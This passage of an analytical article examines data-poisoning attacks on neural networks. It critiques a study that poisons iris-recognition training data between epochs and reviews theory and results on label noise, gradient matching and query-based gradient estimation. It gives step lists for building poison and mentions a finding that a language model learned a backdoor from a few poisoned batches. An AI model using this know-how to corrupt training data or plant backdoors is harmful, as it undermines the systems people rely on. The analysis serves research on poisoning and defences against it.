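The simulations can also require a great deal of computation, even though the running time is polynomial. For an estimate with an error of at most ξ, *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* prescribes 10 × ln(2/ξ)/ξ² random continuations. An error of 0.1 requires about 3,000, and each one is a complete training run. With 10,000 examples and p at 0.2, the attacker gets about 2,000 chances to tamper and needs two estimates for each, which makes some 12 million training runs. An error of 0.1 would also be far too large to detect the effect of a single example, so the real number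 would be much higher. This is infeasible for a deep network, and computing a gradient would take far less work.

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) describes a later attack that needs fewer training runs. The attacker draws a new example and one random continuation, trains on the result, and repeats this until the model fails on the target, then inserts the new example from that last draw. When the failure rate is 10 per cent, this takes about ten training runs per opening at first, or roughly 20,000 over the whole attack in the example above. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the attack raises a failure rate of μ to at least μ^(1 − p), again apart from a small sampling error. With μ at 10 per cent and p at 0.2, that is about 15.8 per cent.

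The same paper also drops the requirement that the openings be independent, and requires only that each example have the same probability p of being open to the attacker. A round of the iris attack meets that condition because it randomly picks a fixed number of images, each with equal probability. However, the iris attack does not test whether a replacement does harm.

An attacker who sees the complete training set beforehand and chooses which examples to replace could do far more. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) consider m independent examples and a deterministic learner that fails on the target with probability ε. They prove that replacing at most √(m × ln(1/(εγ))) examples with other correctly labeled ones is enough to raise the failure rate to at least 1 − γ. With 10,000 examples, raising the failure rate from 10 to 99 per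 cent takes at most about 263 replacements, or 2.6 per cent of the set.

The proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but not how to find them efficiently. The attacker has to search an enormous number of candidates for a training set that produces the failure and differs from the real one in only a few places. For neural networks, gradients are one practical way to guide this search. The theorem suggests that a little tampering could in principle do great harm, and that an attacker without gradients may fall short mainly because they have no good way to choose the replacements.

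### When learning survives

The results above concern a chosen target. Making a model worse in general, as the iris attack aims to do, is harder if the attacker may use only correct labels. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* proves that p-tampering doesn't prevent learning for any p below 1 in the realizable setting, in which at least one of the models the learner can produce is right about everything.

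The proof relies on the intact examples, which are still a fair random sample because the attacker doesn't choose where the openings fall. A learner that looks for a model consistent with the entire training set will find one, because all the labels are correct, and that model must also fit the intact examples. It therefore has the same guarantee as a model trained on a smaller clean set. For example, with 10,000 examples and p at 0.2, the learner does at least as well as the guarantee for 7,800 clean examples, except for an added failure probability of about 0.03 per cent.

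The guarantee fails if the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a case that, when p is 0.2, has ten equally common items. Under one possible labeling rule all ten have the label 0, and under another the tenth has the label 1. Whenever the tenth item appears, the attacker replaces it with the ninth, labeled 0. The attacker therefore replaces about 10 per cent of the examples, well within its limit of 20 per cent. The learner never sees the tenth item and can only guess its label, however many examples it receives. All the labels it sees are correct, and the attacker follows a fixed rule that requires no gradients or simulation.

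A similar rule would work on the iris data. An attacker who could read the labels might replace every picture of one person with correctly labeled pictures of others. That would alter about 2 per cent of the stored set and leave the network no pictures of that person's eyes to learn from in later epochs.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the iris networks, even when the attacker picks images blindly. Replacing a whole image usually makes its label wrong, and a patched photograph isn't a genuine example of anyone's eye. The proof also assumes that, with enough data, any model that fits the training set will do well on new examples, but large neural networks can fit a training set perfectly and still do badly on new examples. The theory therefore neither predicts nor rules out a successful iris attack.

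## How much harm did the published experiment show?

Al-qudah and colleagues trained three standard image classifiers, DenseNet, VGG and Xception, on iris photographs, first with clean data and then with tampering. They set α to 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent, tampered after every epoch or only after the first, and used patches or whole-image replacement. This gave 16 poisoned settings per network, or 48 in all. Every run lasted ten epochs.

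The photographs come from a Chinese research collection, CASIA Iris Subject Ageing. Al-qudah and colleagues used only the 2009 images from one type of sensor. Some of these images show people with glasses or partly closed eyes. The test set had 4,800 images, 100 for each person.

The researchers took four measurements:

- **Average top probability.** For each test image, the network gives a probability for each of the 48 people. This measure takes the largest one and averages it over the test set. It reflects how confident the network is, whether or not it is right.
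- **F-score.** For each person, this combines the share of that person's images that the network recognised with the share of its uses of that name that were correct. The result is the average over all 48 people.
- **Added training time.**
- **Average loss change.** This is the average change in the loss from one epoch to the next.

The paper's main results are these:

| | DenseNet | VGG | Xception |
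|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in average top probability | 15.37% | 14.68% | 24.88% |
| Average fall in F-score | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Tampering added at most 63 seconds to a run. The average loss change was positive in every run with tampering after each epoch and an α of at least 10 per cent, and negative in every run with a single round of tampering.

Al-qudah and colleagues present the two rows of the table together as evidence that the attack is both effective and stealthy, but the first row gives each network's result in its worst setting, while the second gives an average, apparently over all sixteen settings. Half of those settings had only one round of tampering. If the single-round runs lost nothing, the nine-round VGG runs lost 3.8 points on average, and the worst of them lost more. The largest fall in F-score came from VGG with α at 20 per cent and replacement after every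 epoch, but they don't state its size in the text.

The average falls in F-score are small in absolute terms. The test set has the same number of images for each person, so the F-score should be close to accuracy. A fall of 1.2 to 1.9 points would then mean roughly 60 to 90 more mistakes in 4,800 images.

### The rising loss

Al-qudah and colleagues treat a positive average loss change as a sign of noisy, unstable training. If ℓ₁ to ℓ₁₀ are the losses in the ten epochs, the measure is

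[(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₃ − ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ₁₀ − ℓ₉)] / 9 = (ℓ₁₀ − ℓ₁) / 9.

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The printed formula starts one step earlier, with ℓ₀, but the intermediate losses cancel there too, and its divisor of 9 fits the version above. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish stable training from unstable training. A loss that climbs steadily from 0.50 to 0.59 scores 0.01, and so does one that starts and ends at the same values but swings between 0.2 and 2.0 along the way.

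The average loss change is a single number that compares two epochs. It isn't a gradient, which has one entry for every weight or every pixel. Al-qudah and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the attack could "flip the sign of the loss gradient".

It is also unclear from the paper whether the loss was measured on the training images or on held-out ones. If it was measured on the training images, the first epoch's figure comes from clean data and the tenth epoch's from data that is up to 87 per cent altered. The loss would then rise partly because the later data contain wrong labels that no network could predict.

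The table below shows how large this effect could be in the replacement runs by giving the lowest average loss a network could reach in the tenth epoch without memorising individual altered examples. The third column assumes that the attacker drew a separate replacement for each image, as in the earlier calculation for random labels. The last column assumes one repeated photograph per round. A network then does best by giving all 48 names equal probability for the repeated photographs, at a loss of ln 48 = 3.87 each, and getting everything else right.

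| α, tampering after every epoch | Altered share in epoch 10 | Lowest loss, separate replacements | Lowest loss, repeated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 61% | 2.98 | 2.37 |
| 15% | 77% | 3.46 | 2.97 |
| 20% | 87% | 3.69 | 3.35 |

On clean data, the lowest possible loss is close to zero. A network whose loss was 1.5 in the clean first epoch would show a rising training loss in almost all of these cases, even if it had become better at recognising irises. Patching doesn't change the labels, so these floors don't apply to it, but patched images are harder to classify and can also raise the training loss.

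A rising loss on clean held-out images would be better evidence of harm, but the loss can rise without the network making more mistakes. If a network gives the right person a probability of 95 per cent, the loss on that image is 0.05. At 70 per cent the loss is 0.36, about seven times as high, even though the network still identifies the person correctly.

Whichever loss it was, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attack is stealthy. Developers routinely monitor the loss during training, and they would have an obvious reason to investigate if it ended higher than it began.

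### Frequency or dose

Al-qudah and colleagues conclude that more frequent tampering makes the attack more effective. Their clearest example is Xception with whole-image replacement and α at 20 per cent. Its average top probability fell by 24.88 per cent when they tampered after every epoch and by 5 per cent when they tampered once. But the network trained on three times as much altered data when they tampered after every epoch, and that could account for the whole difference.

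The paper compares frequencies only at equal α, so it never compares α = 5 per cent after every epoch with α = 20 per cent once, although these two settings give nearly equal exposure. It reports that the loss rose in every nine-round run only when α was at least 10 per cent. This suggests that at 5 per cent the loss still fell in at least one nine-round run, as it did in all the single-round runs. However, the average loss change would be a poor measure for comparing the two settings. By the tenth epoch the nine-round run has almost twice as much altered data as the single-round run, so its training loss would be higher even if the two networks were equally good. Top probability and F-score on clean test images would be better measures.

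A useful further control would be a static attack with the same exposure as the heaviest runs, which would show whether poisoning between epochs achieves anything that ordinary poisoning doesn't. Another would be a single round after epoch 1 that altered about 61 per cent of the images, which would match that exposure while keeping the first epoch clean. If this single round did as much harm as nine rounds of 20 per cent, repeating the attack would be unnecessary.

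### Missing repeats

The paper mentions cross-validation, which normally involves several training runs on different parts of the data, but it doesn't report how much the results varied between runs. Chance alone can make such runs differ by a few points. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text classifier on two random selections of 564 examples from the same collection, and the two versions differed by 2.3 points in accuracy. That is more than the average fall in F-score for any of the iris networks. But with all 2,818 examples, four runs agreed to within 0.1 points. Without figures for repeated runs, we can't tell which case the iris networks resemble.

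If each network had only one clean run for comparison, an unusually good or bad one would shift all sixteen differences by the same amount, and averaging them wouldn't remove the error. The paper's consistent trends are more convincing than its individual figures. The average top probability fell as α rose in every series of runs, which is unlikely to be chance.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a follow-up. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a direction for future research.

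### Why did accuracy barely fall?

One possible reason, based on the earlier calculation, is that random labels reduce a network's confidence before they change its answers. Khan and Misri found the same pattern when they replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested the classifier on examples whose labels they had not changed.

| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence |
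|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 53.8% |

With 20 per cent of labels wrong, confidence fell by 22 points and accuracy by 3.4, close to the worst iris results. Each noisy row is a single run. The researchers also adjusted the classifier's confidence using data with the same share of wrong labels, so some of the fall in confidence may come from that step. When they chose wrong labels that the classifier already tended to confuse with the right ones, accuracy fell by 7.4 points at the same 20 per cent, more than twice as much. An attacker who spreads wrong labels evenly, as replacement does, causes less damage with the same number of them.

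Neural networks can tolerate far more random noise than this if they have enough good data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled images to standard training sets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still got more than 90 per cent right with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85 per cent with ten random labels for every correct one. They suggest that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. The heaviest iris runs had only about six and a half altered images for every intact one in the tenth epoch.

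Rolnick and colleagues, however, kept all the correct examples and added noise, whereas the iris attacker overwrites the originals. This matters because they found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. With ten random labels for every correct one, their network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits, or 200 of each, to reach 90 per cent accuracy. After nine rounds at α = 20 per cent, only about 4,400 iris images remained intact, or 93 per person. But the networks had already trained on all 33,112 in the first epoch and on about 26,500 intact ones in the second, so they had seen many more good images than the 4,400 left at the end.

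The confidence explanation also fits the heaviest replacement runs poorly. If every replacement was a separate draw, the best-fitting probability for the right person at the end of training would be about 15 per cent. The reported fall of 24.88 per cent leaves the average far above that, unless the clean Xception was already very unsure. Something must have kept the networks from adapting fully to the altered data.

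Ten epochs may have been too few, because networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise wrong labels later. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured this in a small network trained on MNIST for 200 epochs, with wrong labels present from the start. After five epochs, the network still predicted the true digit for 96 per cent of the mislabelled training images when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and for 83 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200, accuracy on new images had fallen from a peak of 97.3 per cent to 85.5 per cent at the lower noise level, and from 86.3 to 20 per cent at the higher one.

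If the iris networks followed a similar schedule, training ended just as the serious damage would have begun. The number of epochs doesn't transfer directly, because the iris networks had a different design and a harder task. But the attack also makes memorisation difficult. At α = 20 per cent with nine rounds, each place in the stored set gets 1.8 replacements on average and spends 5.5 of the ten epochs altered. If the replacements were drawn independently, each wrong pairing of picture and label lasted only about three epochs before the attacker overwrote it or training ended.

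Longer training might not have hurt much at lower noise levels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with randomly labelled cars making up 20 per cent of the training images. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted all the random labels, and then lost little. The same held when the randomly labelled images were cats and dogs. The iris networks are deep, so they may behave more like the larger, deeper networks, at least in the single-round runs. That may not hold for the nine-round runs, because heavier noise badly damaged the deep network that Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained for 120 epochs.

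The other possible explanation is that each round used copies of a single photograph, which a network could learn to treat as a special case. Rolnick and colleagues ran a comparable test by adding randomly labeled images of pure visual noise to CIFAR-10. Accuracy didn't drop however many they added, presumably because the network could easily tell the noise from real pictures. Treating the photograph as a special case would explain why both confidence and accuracy held up in the heaviest runs.

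Either the short training run or the repeated photographs could explain the published figures. Training for 100 epochs instead of ten would help distinguish between these explanations, because wrong labels on different photographs should do more damage as the network memorises them, while copies of nine photographs should not. Neither explanation is needed for the patching runs, since most patched images still show the right person's eye under the right label.

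### Does early or late tampering matter more?

The iris attack leaves the first epoch clean and does most of its damage to the data late in the run, but some research suggests that corrupting the data earlier would harm the network more. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred all the images in CIFAR-10 at the start of training, then restored them and trained for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high. Blurring the images for only 40 epochs did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) applies the same idea to efficiency, keeping the full dataset until the critical period ends and only then discarding examples.

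The damage in these experiments also depended on the type of corruption, though. Shuffling the labels early in training did no lasting damage once the labels were corrected, and replacing every image with random noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about real images from noise. Whole-image replacement in the iris attack mainly puts wrong labels on sharp photographs, so damage from its early rounds should be among the easier kinds to repair.

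Patching probably does little lasting harm. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) repeated the blur experiment and tried many other corruptions. Moderate spatter, which imitates drops on a camera lens and covers parts of the picture, caused no measurable lasting harm. Pawlak also found that raising the learning rate back to its initial value after the corrupted phase removed almost all the harm from blur. Training first on only 1,000 clean images did more harm than blur, but the same reset removed it completely.

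All these experiments gave the network a long period of clean training afterwards, whereas the iris attacker keeps increasing the altered share until training ends. The harm therefore doesn't have to be lasting to show up in the final model, and late tampering has an advantage because the network has no time to unlearn it. Evidence from language models is consistent with this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a model learned a backdoor after four fully poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean data it had already seen. Clean training afterwards gradually weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. However, a backdoor teaches one consistent response to a trigger, so a model may learn it much faster than scattered wrong labels.

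In an iris-type attack, late tampering therefore looks more harmful if training ends soon afterwards, and early tampering matters mainly if it distorts the images themselves in a way the network can't later correct. The two iris settings with nearly equal exposure could test this directly, since they differ mainly in timing.

### Stealth or little harm?

Al-qudah and colleagues count the small fall in F-score as a success because a victim who checks only the F-score would not notice the attack. They define the attack's goal as making the network produce faulty probabilities, and it did that. But they also say the attack is meant to make the model faulty in general, and it did little harm of that kind, since the model still gives nearly all the same correct answers.

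The second reading fits the evidence better. A small fall in accuracy is useful cover only if the attack does some other harm, and the only other possible harm in the experiment is the loss of confidence. Attacks designed with gradients can do much more damage. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) reduced networks to random guessing, in a worst-case scenario, with as little as 1 per cent of the data poisoned. The iris attacker, by comparison, altered up to 87 per cent of the stored set.

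The loss of confidence could still matter in a real iris scanner. Suppose a door opens only when the top probability is at least 90 per cent. If a clean network typically gives 95 per cent and a poisoned one about 71 per cent, the door would stay shut for many people whom the network had identified correctly. The operator could partly fix this by using a set of clean images to rescale the network's scores, which would raise the top probabilities without changing which person ranks first. Al-qudah and colleagues mention the danger that biometric systems could reject authorised people, but they didn't test the networks with a threshold or count how many people a poisoned scanner would turn away.

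## What do gradients give an attacker, and can they be estimated?

An attacker who uses gradients can start from the result they want and work back to the data that would produce it. The problem has two levels, because the attacker picks the data but the victim's training turns that data into weights:

choose D to make A(θ\*) as large as possible,
where θ\* are the weights that make the training loss L(θ; D) as small as possible.

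D is the training set, including the altered examples, and A is a score for the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, A is the model's loss on clean held-out images. In a targeted attack, A rises as the model becomes more likely to give one chosen test image the label the attacker wants. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. The attacker is the leader and the victim's training is the follower.

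The attacker would like the gradient of A with respect to the pixels of a training image, which shows how to change each pixel to get closer to the goal. This gradient is much harder to compute than the equivalent one for an image shown to a trained model, which takes only one backward pass through the network.

### Why the gradient runs through all of training

The chain rule splits the gradient for a training image x into two factors:

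∂A/∂x = ∂A/∂θ\* × ∂θ\*/∂x.

The first factor is the gradient of the goal with respect to the finished weights, which takes one backward pass to compute. The second is how much each finished weight would have changed if a pixel of x had been slightly different. The weights come from a long series of updates, and a change in x can affect every update.

Let Jₜ be the response of the weights to the pixels of x after t updates, and let Gₜ be the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights. Differentiating the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηGₜ gives

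Jₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηHₜ) Jₜ − η ∂Gₜ/∂x,

where Hₜ is the rate at which Gₜ changes with the weights. The last term is the direct effect of x, and is zero unless x is in the current batch. The first term carries every earlier effect forward, because different weights lead to different gradients at all later steps.

For the single-weight learner that estimates an average, the gradient is θ − z, so H is always 1. With η = 0.1, adding 1 to the last number raises the final estimate by 0.1. Adding 1 to a number seen ten updates earlier raises the final estimate by 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035.

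In a neural network, Hₜ is a matrix that changes at every step. A small network with 1.6 million weights has an Hₜ with about 2.6 trillion entries. A program can multiply by this matrix without writing it out, but it has to repeat the multiplication for every update, using the weights from that point in training. Forty epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in batches of 100, take 20,000 updates. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes the direct calculation as intractable for deep networks.

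### Shortcuts

The influence-function method ignores the path of training and looks only at where it ends. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero there. After a small change to x, the minimum moves to wherever that gradient is zero again, which gives

∂θ\*/∂x = −H⁻¹ × ∂G/∂x,

with G and H now computed on the whole training set at the finished weights. For an average of n numbers the formula gives 1/n, as it should, since raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the average by 1/n. The method suits models whose loss has a single lowest point. A deep network has many low points and usually stops short of all of them, so the formula is only an approximation there.

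The back-gradient attack, published in 2017, follows the training path for only a limited number of updates. Lu and colleagues ran it on the full MNIST set, with poison equal to 3 per cent of the training set. Against a small convolutional network, it took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Their own attack, which repeatedly applies a version of the influence formula while the network is still training, took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Much of the time saved came from training a second network to produce all the poisoned images together, whereas the back-gradient attack designs them one by one.

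MetaPoison (2020) traced the poison's effect through only two training updates, but averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that on CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training.

Their own method, gradient matching, doesn't follow the training run at all. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of an otter as a dog. Adding that photograph to the training set with the label "dog" would probably work, but a person checking the data could spot it. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that they push the weights in the direction that the mislabelled otter would have pushed them:

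1. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed.
2. The attacker computes a, the gradient with respect to the weights of the loss on the otter with the label "dog".
3. The attacker picks a small number of dog pictures, alters them slightly at random, and computes b, the sum of their gradients with respect to the weights.
4. The attacker adjusts the pixels to lower 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|), keeping every change within a fixed limit.
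5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, adjusting the pixels 250 times from each of eight random starts, and keeps the best set.

The fraction in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 1 although the first is five times as long. Geiping and colleagues ignored length because gradient sizes vary too much during training for any fixed set of images to match them throughout.

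An ordinary training update provably also brings the attacker's goal closer if the step is small enough and the angle between the victim's training gradient and the attacker's gradient is less than 90 degrees. The method aligns the two gradients at only one set of weights, so the alignment could disappear as the victim trains. In one test, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after an early phase on clean data.

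The attack made ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, give the attacker's answer in 90 per cent of trials with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered and no pixel value changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, it succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with 0.05 per cent of the images altered and no pixel value changed by more than 8. Preparing the ImageNet poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

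This attacker is static and takes all its gradients from a surrogate, not the victim model, so success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded 45 per cent of the time against other ResNet-18 networks, 36 per cent against MobileNet-V2 and only 8 per cent against VGG11, which belongs to the same family as one of the iris networks. Using six surrogates, two of each design, raised these rates to 49, 38 and 35 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can therefore partly compensate by using several surrogates.

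### How well do targeted attacks hold up?

Success rates can differ greatly between targets, which averages like these don't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and tested each of these 900 attacks on eight networks, with 1 per cent of the training set altered. The average success rate was 78.9 per cent. Of the attacks, 58.7 per cent worked on all eight networks, but 17.4 per cent worked less than 40 per cent of the time.

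They then tried to predict which images would be hard to attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and scored each test image by how often the networks classified it correctly across all epochs. The attack succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time for the 50 planes with the highest scores and 93.8 per cent of the time for the 50 with the lowest. The finished network's confidence was a poor substitute for this score. Some images that it classified with over 98 per cent confidence were still easy to attack if they had often been misclassified in earlier epochs.

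The gap widened as the attacker's budget shrank, as their results for pictures of dogs show:

| Share of training set altered | Success on consistently recognised dogs | Success on often misclassified dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Some of the success on easy images may not be due to the attack, because the clean network already gave the attacker's answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and class across all ten classes. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations from a later analysis but don't mention removing them from this one. The score also didn't predict difficulty on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and few pictures of each.

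The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, so the success rates are for a strong attacker. Even with this knowledge, targeted attacks don't work reliably on every image, and they work best on images that were already difficult for the network.

### Recomputing the poison during training

A static attacker has to guess what weights the victim will have when it meets the poison. A dynamic attacker who can read the current weights can design poison for those weights, and the problem becomes simpler because the attacker can plan for just the next update. If v is the gradient of the loss on clean held-out images with respect to the weights, and G is the gradient of the next training batch, one update changes the held-out loss by about

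−η (v · G).

Normally v and G point in roughly the same direction, so the loss falls. The attacker alters the batch to make v · G negative, which raises the loss.

A single altered batch has a limited effect, so Pang and colleagues added a preparatory phase, which they call accumulative. In each preparatory batch, the attacker balances two aims. The batch's gradient should stay close to the clean one, so that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. It should also move the weights towards a point where v and the gradient of a later "trigger" batch are opposed. The second aim requires second derivatives, because the attacker has to know how the gradients change with the weights.

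In the most striking result, a CIFAR-10 network trained for 40 clean epochs and then went through 1,000 preparatory updates, which left its accuracy at 82.09 per cent. A single further update on a clean trigger batch cut that to 27.66 per cent, so all the damage came from the preparation. Without preparation, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent under the same limit on gradient length.

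These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. The attacker altered the submitted gradients directly, which allows far more freedom than altering images, so the figures don't show what altered images can do. When Pang and colleagues altered images instead, the final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points. Preparation still made a large difference. With pixel changes of up to a tenth of the full range, a poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 11.0 points after preparation.

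Bouaziz and colleagues made poisoned images much more effective by recomputing them at every update and letting them look like anything. Their attacker knows the victim's current weights and update rule. It can't see the clean batch, but it has similar data of its own, from which it computes a harmful gradient at each update. It then searches for images whose gradient with respect to the weights is as close as possible to the harmful one. The victim trains on these images together with the clean batch. The images only have to be valid, with whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label from the normal list.

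The researchers tried three harmful gradients. One is meant to reverse the direction of training, and another to turn it by 90 degrees so that training stalls. The third, called Little is Enough, starts from the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's normal variation between examples. With poison making up 1 per cent of each batch, the first two slowed training slightly at most. Little is Enough made three of four runs diverge under the ordinary update rule, leaving the network no better than guessing.

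The poisoned images failed to reduce networks trained with Adam to guessing. Adam is a common alternative that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Without poison, the Adam network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1 per cent, at epoch 4. With 1 per cent poison, its best was 66.3 per cent at epoch 6, and with 20 per cent poison, it was 62.1 per cent at epoch 22. But when the attacker sent the gradients directly instead of imitating them with images, 1 per cent was enough to reduce the Adam network to guessing. A 32×32 colour image has only 3,072 adjustable values, while this network had 1.6 million weights, so the attacker often can't find images that produce the intended gradient.

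The same paper comes closest to a matched comparison with gradient-free poisoning, in a run where images with random pixel values made up 1 per cent of each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues plot the model's accuracy during this run beside its accuracy under the three designed attacks, but don't state the exact value or discuss the result. Rolnick and colleagues' earlier finding that any number of pure-noise images left accuracy unchanged suggests that the random images did little harm. Even an exact value would be weak evidence about the iris attack, which uses real photographs. No one seems to have tested patches or whole-image replacement at the same 1 per cent against poison designed with gradients.

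Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now, mainly because the attacker has to read the weights and add data at every update. An attacker who read the weights only between epochs would have to design poison for a network that was about to change. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, the weights would be updated 500 times before the attacker could read them again. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether poison computed less often would still work.

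### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can't compute a gradient may still be able to measure how the result responds to small changes. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) bases a poisoning attack, ZO-Min-Max, on such measurements. "ZO" stands for zeroth-order, meaning the method uses only a function's values, not its derivatives.

Let h(x) be the quantity the attacker can measure when the data is x, and let d be the number of values in x. The two-point estimator works as follows:

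1. Measure h(x).
2. Pick a random direction u of length 1.
3. Move a small distance s in that direction and measure h(x + su).
4. Take d × [h(x + su) − h(x)]/s × u as the estimate of the gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for q directions and average the estimates.

Suppose x has two components and the true gradient is (3, 4). In the direction (1, 0), h rises by 3 per unit of distance, so the estimate is 2 × 3 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). In the direction (0, 1), the estimate is (0, 8). The average of the two estimates is (3, 4), the true gradient. Two random directions are rarely at right angles, so the average usually differs from the true gradient.

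Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the mean squared error that grows as 1/b + d/q, where b is the number of examples behind each measurement. The term d/q is the problem for images, because the attacker has to try more directions as the number of values increases. If the measurements have no noise and s is very small, the mean squared error is exactly (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient.

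Their poisoning experiment had far fewer values to estimate. They generated 1,000 artificial examples with 100 features each and used 700 of them to train a logistic regression. The attacker added the same alteration to 15 per cent of the training examples (about 105). Accuracy fell from 94 per cent to below 70, comparable to the result with true gradients. The attack ran for 50,000 rounds and used only five random directions at a time.

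Each query in this experiment took little compute because it only measured the loss on a batch of 100 examples, for data and weights of the attacker's choosing, without any training. The attacker searched for the poison and the victim's weights at the same time, using estimated gradients for both. That takes about 12 measurements per round, or 600,000 in all.

The attacker can avoid training runs in this way because Liu and colleagues simplified the two-level problem. In their version, the attacker tries to raise the same training loss that the victim tries to lower. But a high training loss doesn't always mean a bad model, since the poisoned examples may just be hard to fit. When Lu and colleagues tested an attack with this simplification against a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 99.13 to 99.55 per cent.

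The alteration was also large. Each feature had a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker could shift it by up to 2. The correct label depended on the sum of the 100 features, which had a standard deviation of 10. Shifting every feature by 2 in the same direction would move the sum by 200, or 20 standard deviations. An attacker who knew how the labels arose could probably have guessed a damaging shift without any queries.

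### The cost for one image

An attacker who targets a neural network through the full two-level problem needs to know how the finished model performs, so each query requires a complete training run on the altered data. For a 32×32 colour image, d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The table shows how long it takes to estimate the gradient once for one such image, assuming ten-minute training runs and noiseless measurements. The cosine measures how closely the estimate's direction matches that of the true gradient.

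| Random directions (q) | Typical error, relative to the gradient's length | Typical cosine | Training runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 times | 0.04 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 5.5 times | 0.18 | 101 | 17 hours |
| 3,072 | equal | 0.71 | 3,073 | 21 days |
| 307,100 | one-tenth | 0.995 | 307,101 | 5.8 years |

An attacker willing to do 3,073 runs would do better to change one pixel value at a time, which gives the whole gradient without the error from random directions. A single step would still take three weeks, so the 250 steps that gradient matching uses would take more than 14 years for one image. Adjusting 500 images together, which is 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, would raise d to about 1.5 million.

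The measurements would also be noisy. A slight change to one image out of 50,000 normally affects the finished model far less than a new random starting point does. The attacker could remove most of this variation by repeating each run with the same random numbers, but only if they controlled the whole training process.

An attacker who tampers between epochs has no such control. The victim trains once, so even an attacker who could measure the loss in all nine gaps of a ten-epoch run would get only nine measurements. To make thousands, the attacker would need a private copy of the victim's network and data. An attacker with that copy would have little reason to estimate gradients from queries, because the shortcuts above would compute them directly. Query-based estimation is useful mainly when an attacker can easily test many inputs but can't see inside the model, and attackers poisoning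 a deep network are rarely in that position.

### What gradients buy

Using gradients lets an attacker do more damage with fewer altered examples. Lu and colleagues compared attacks that each added poison equal to 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set:

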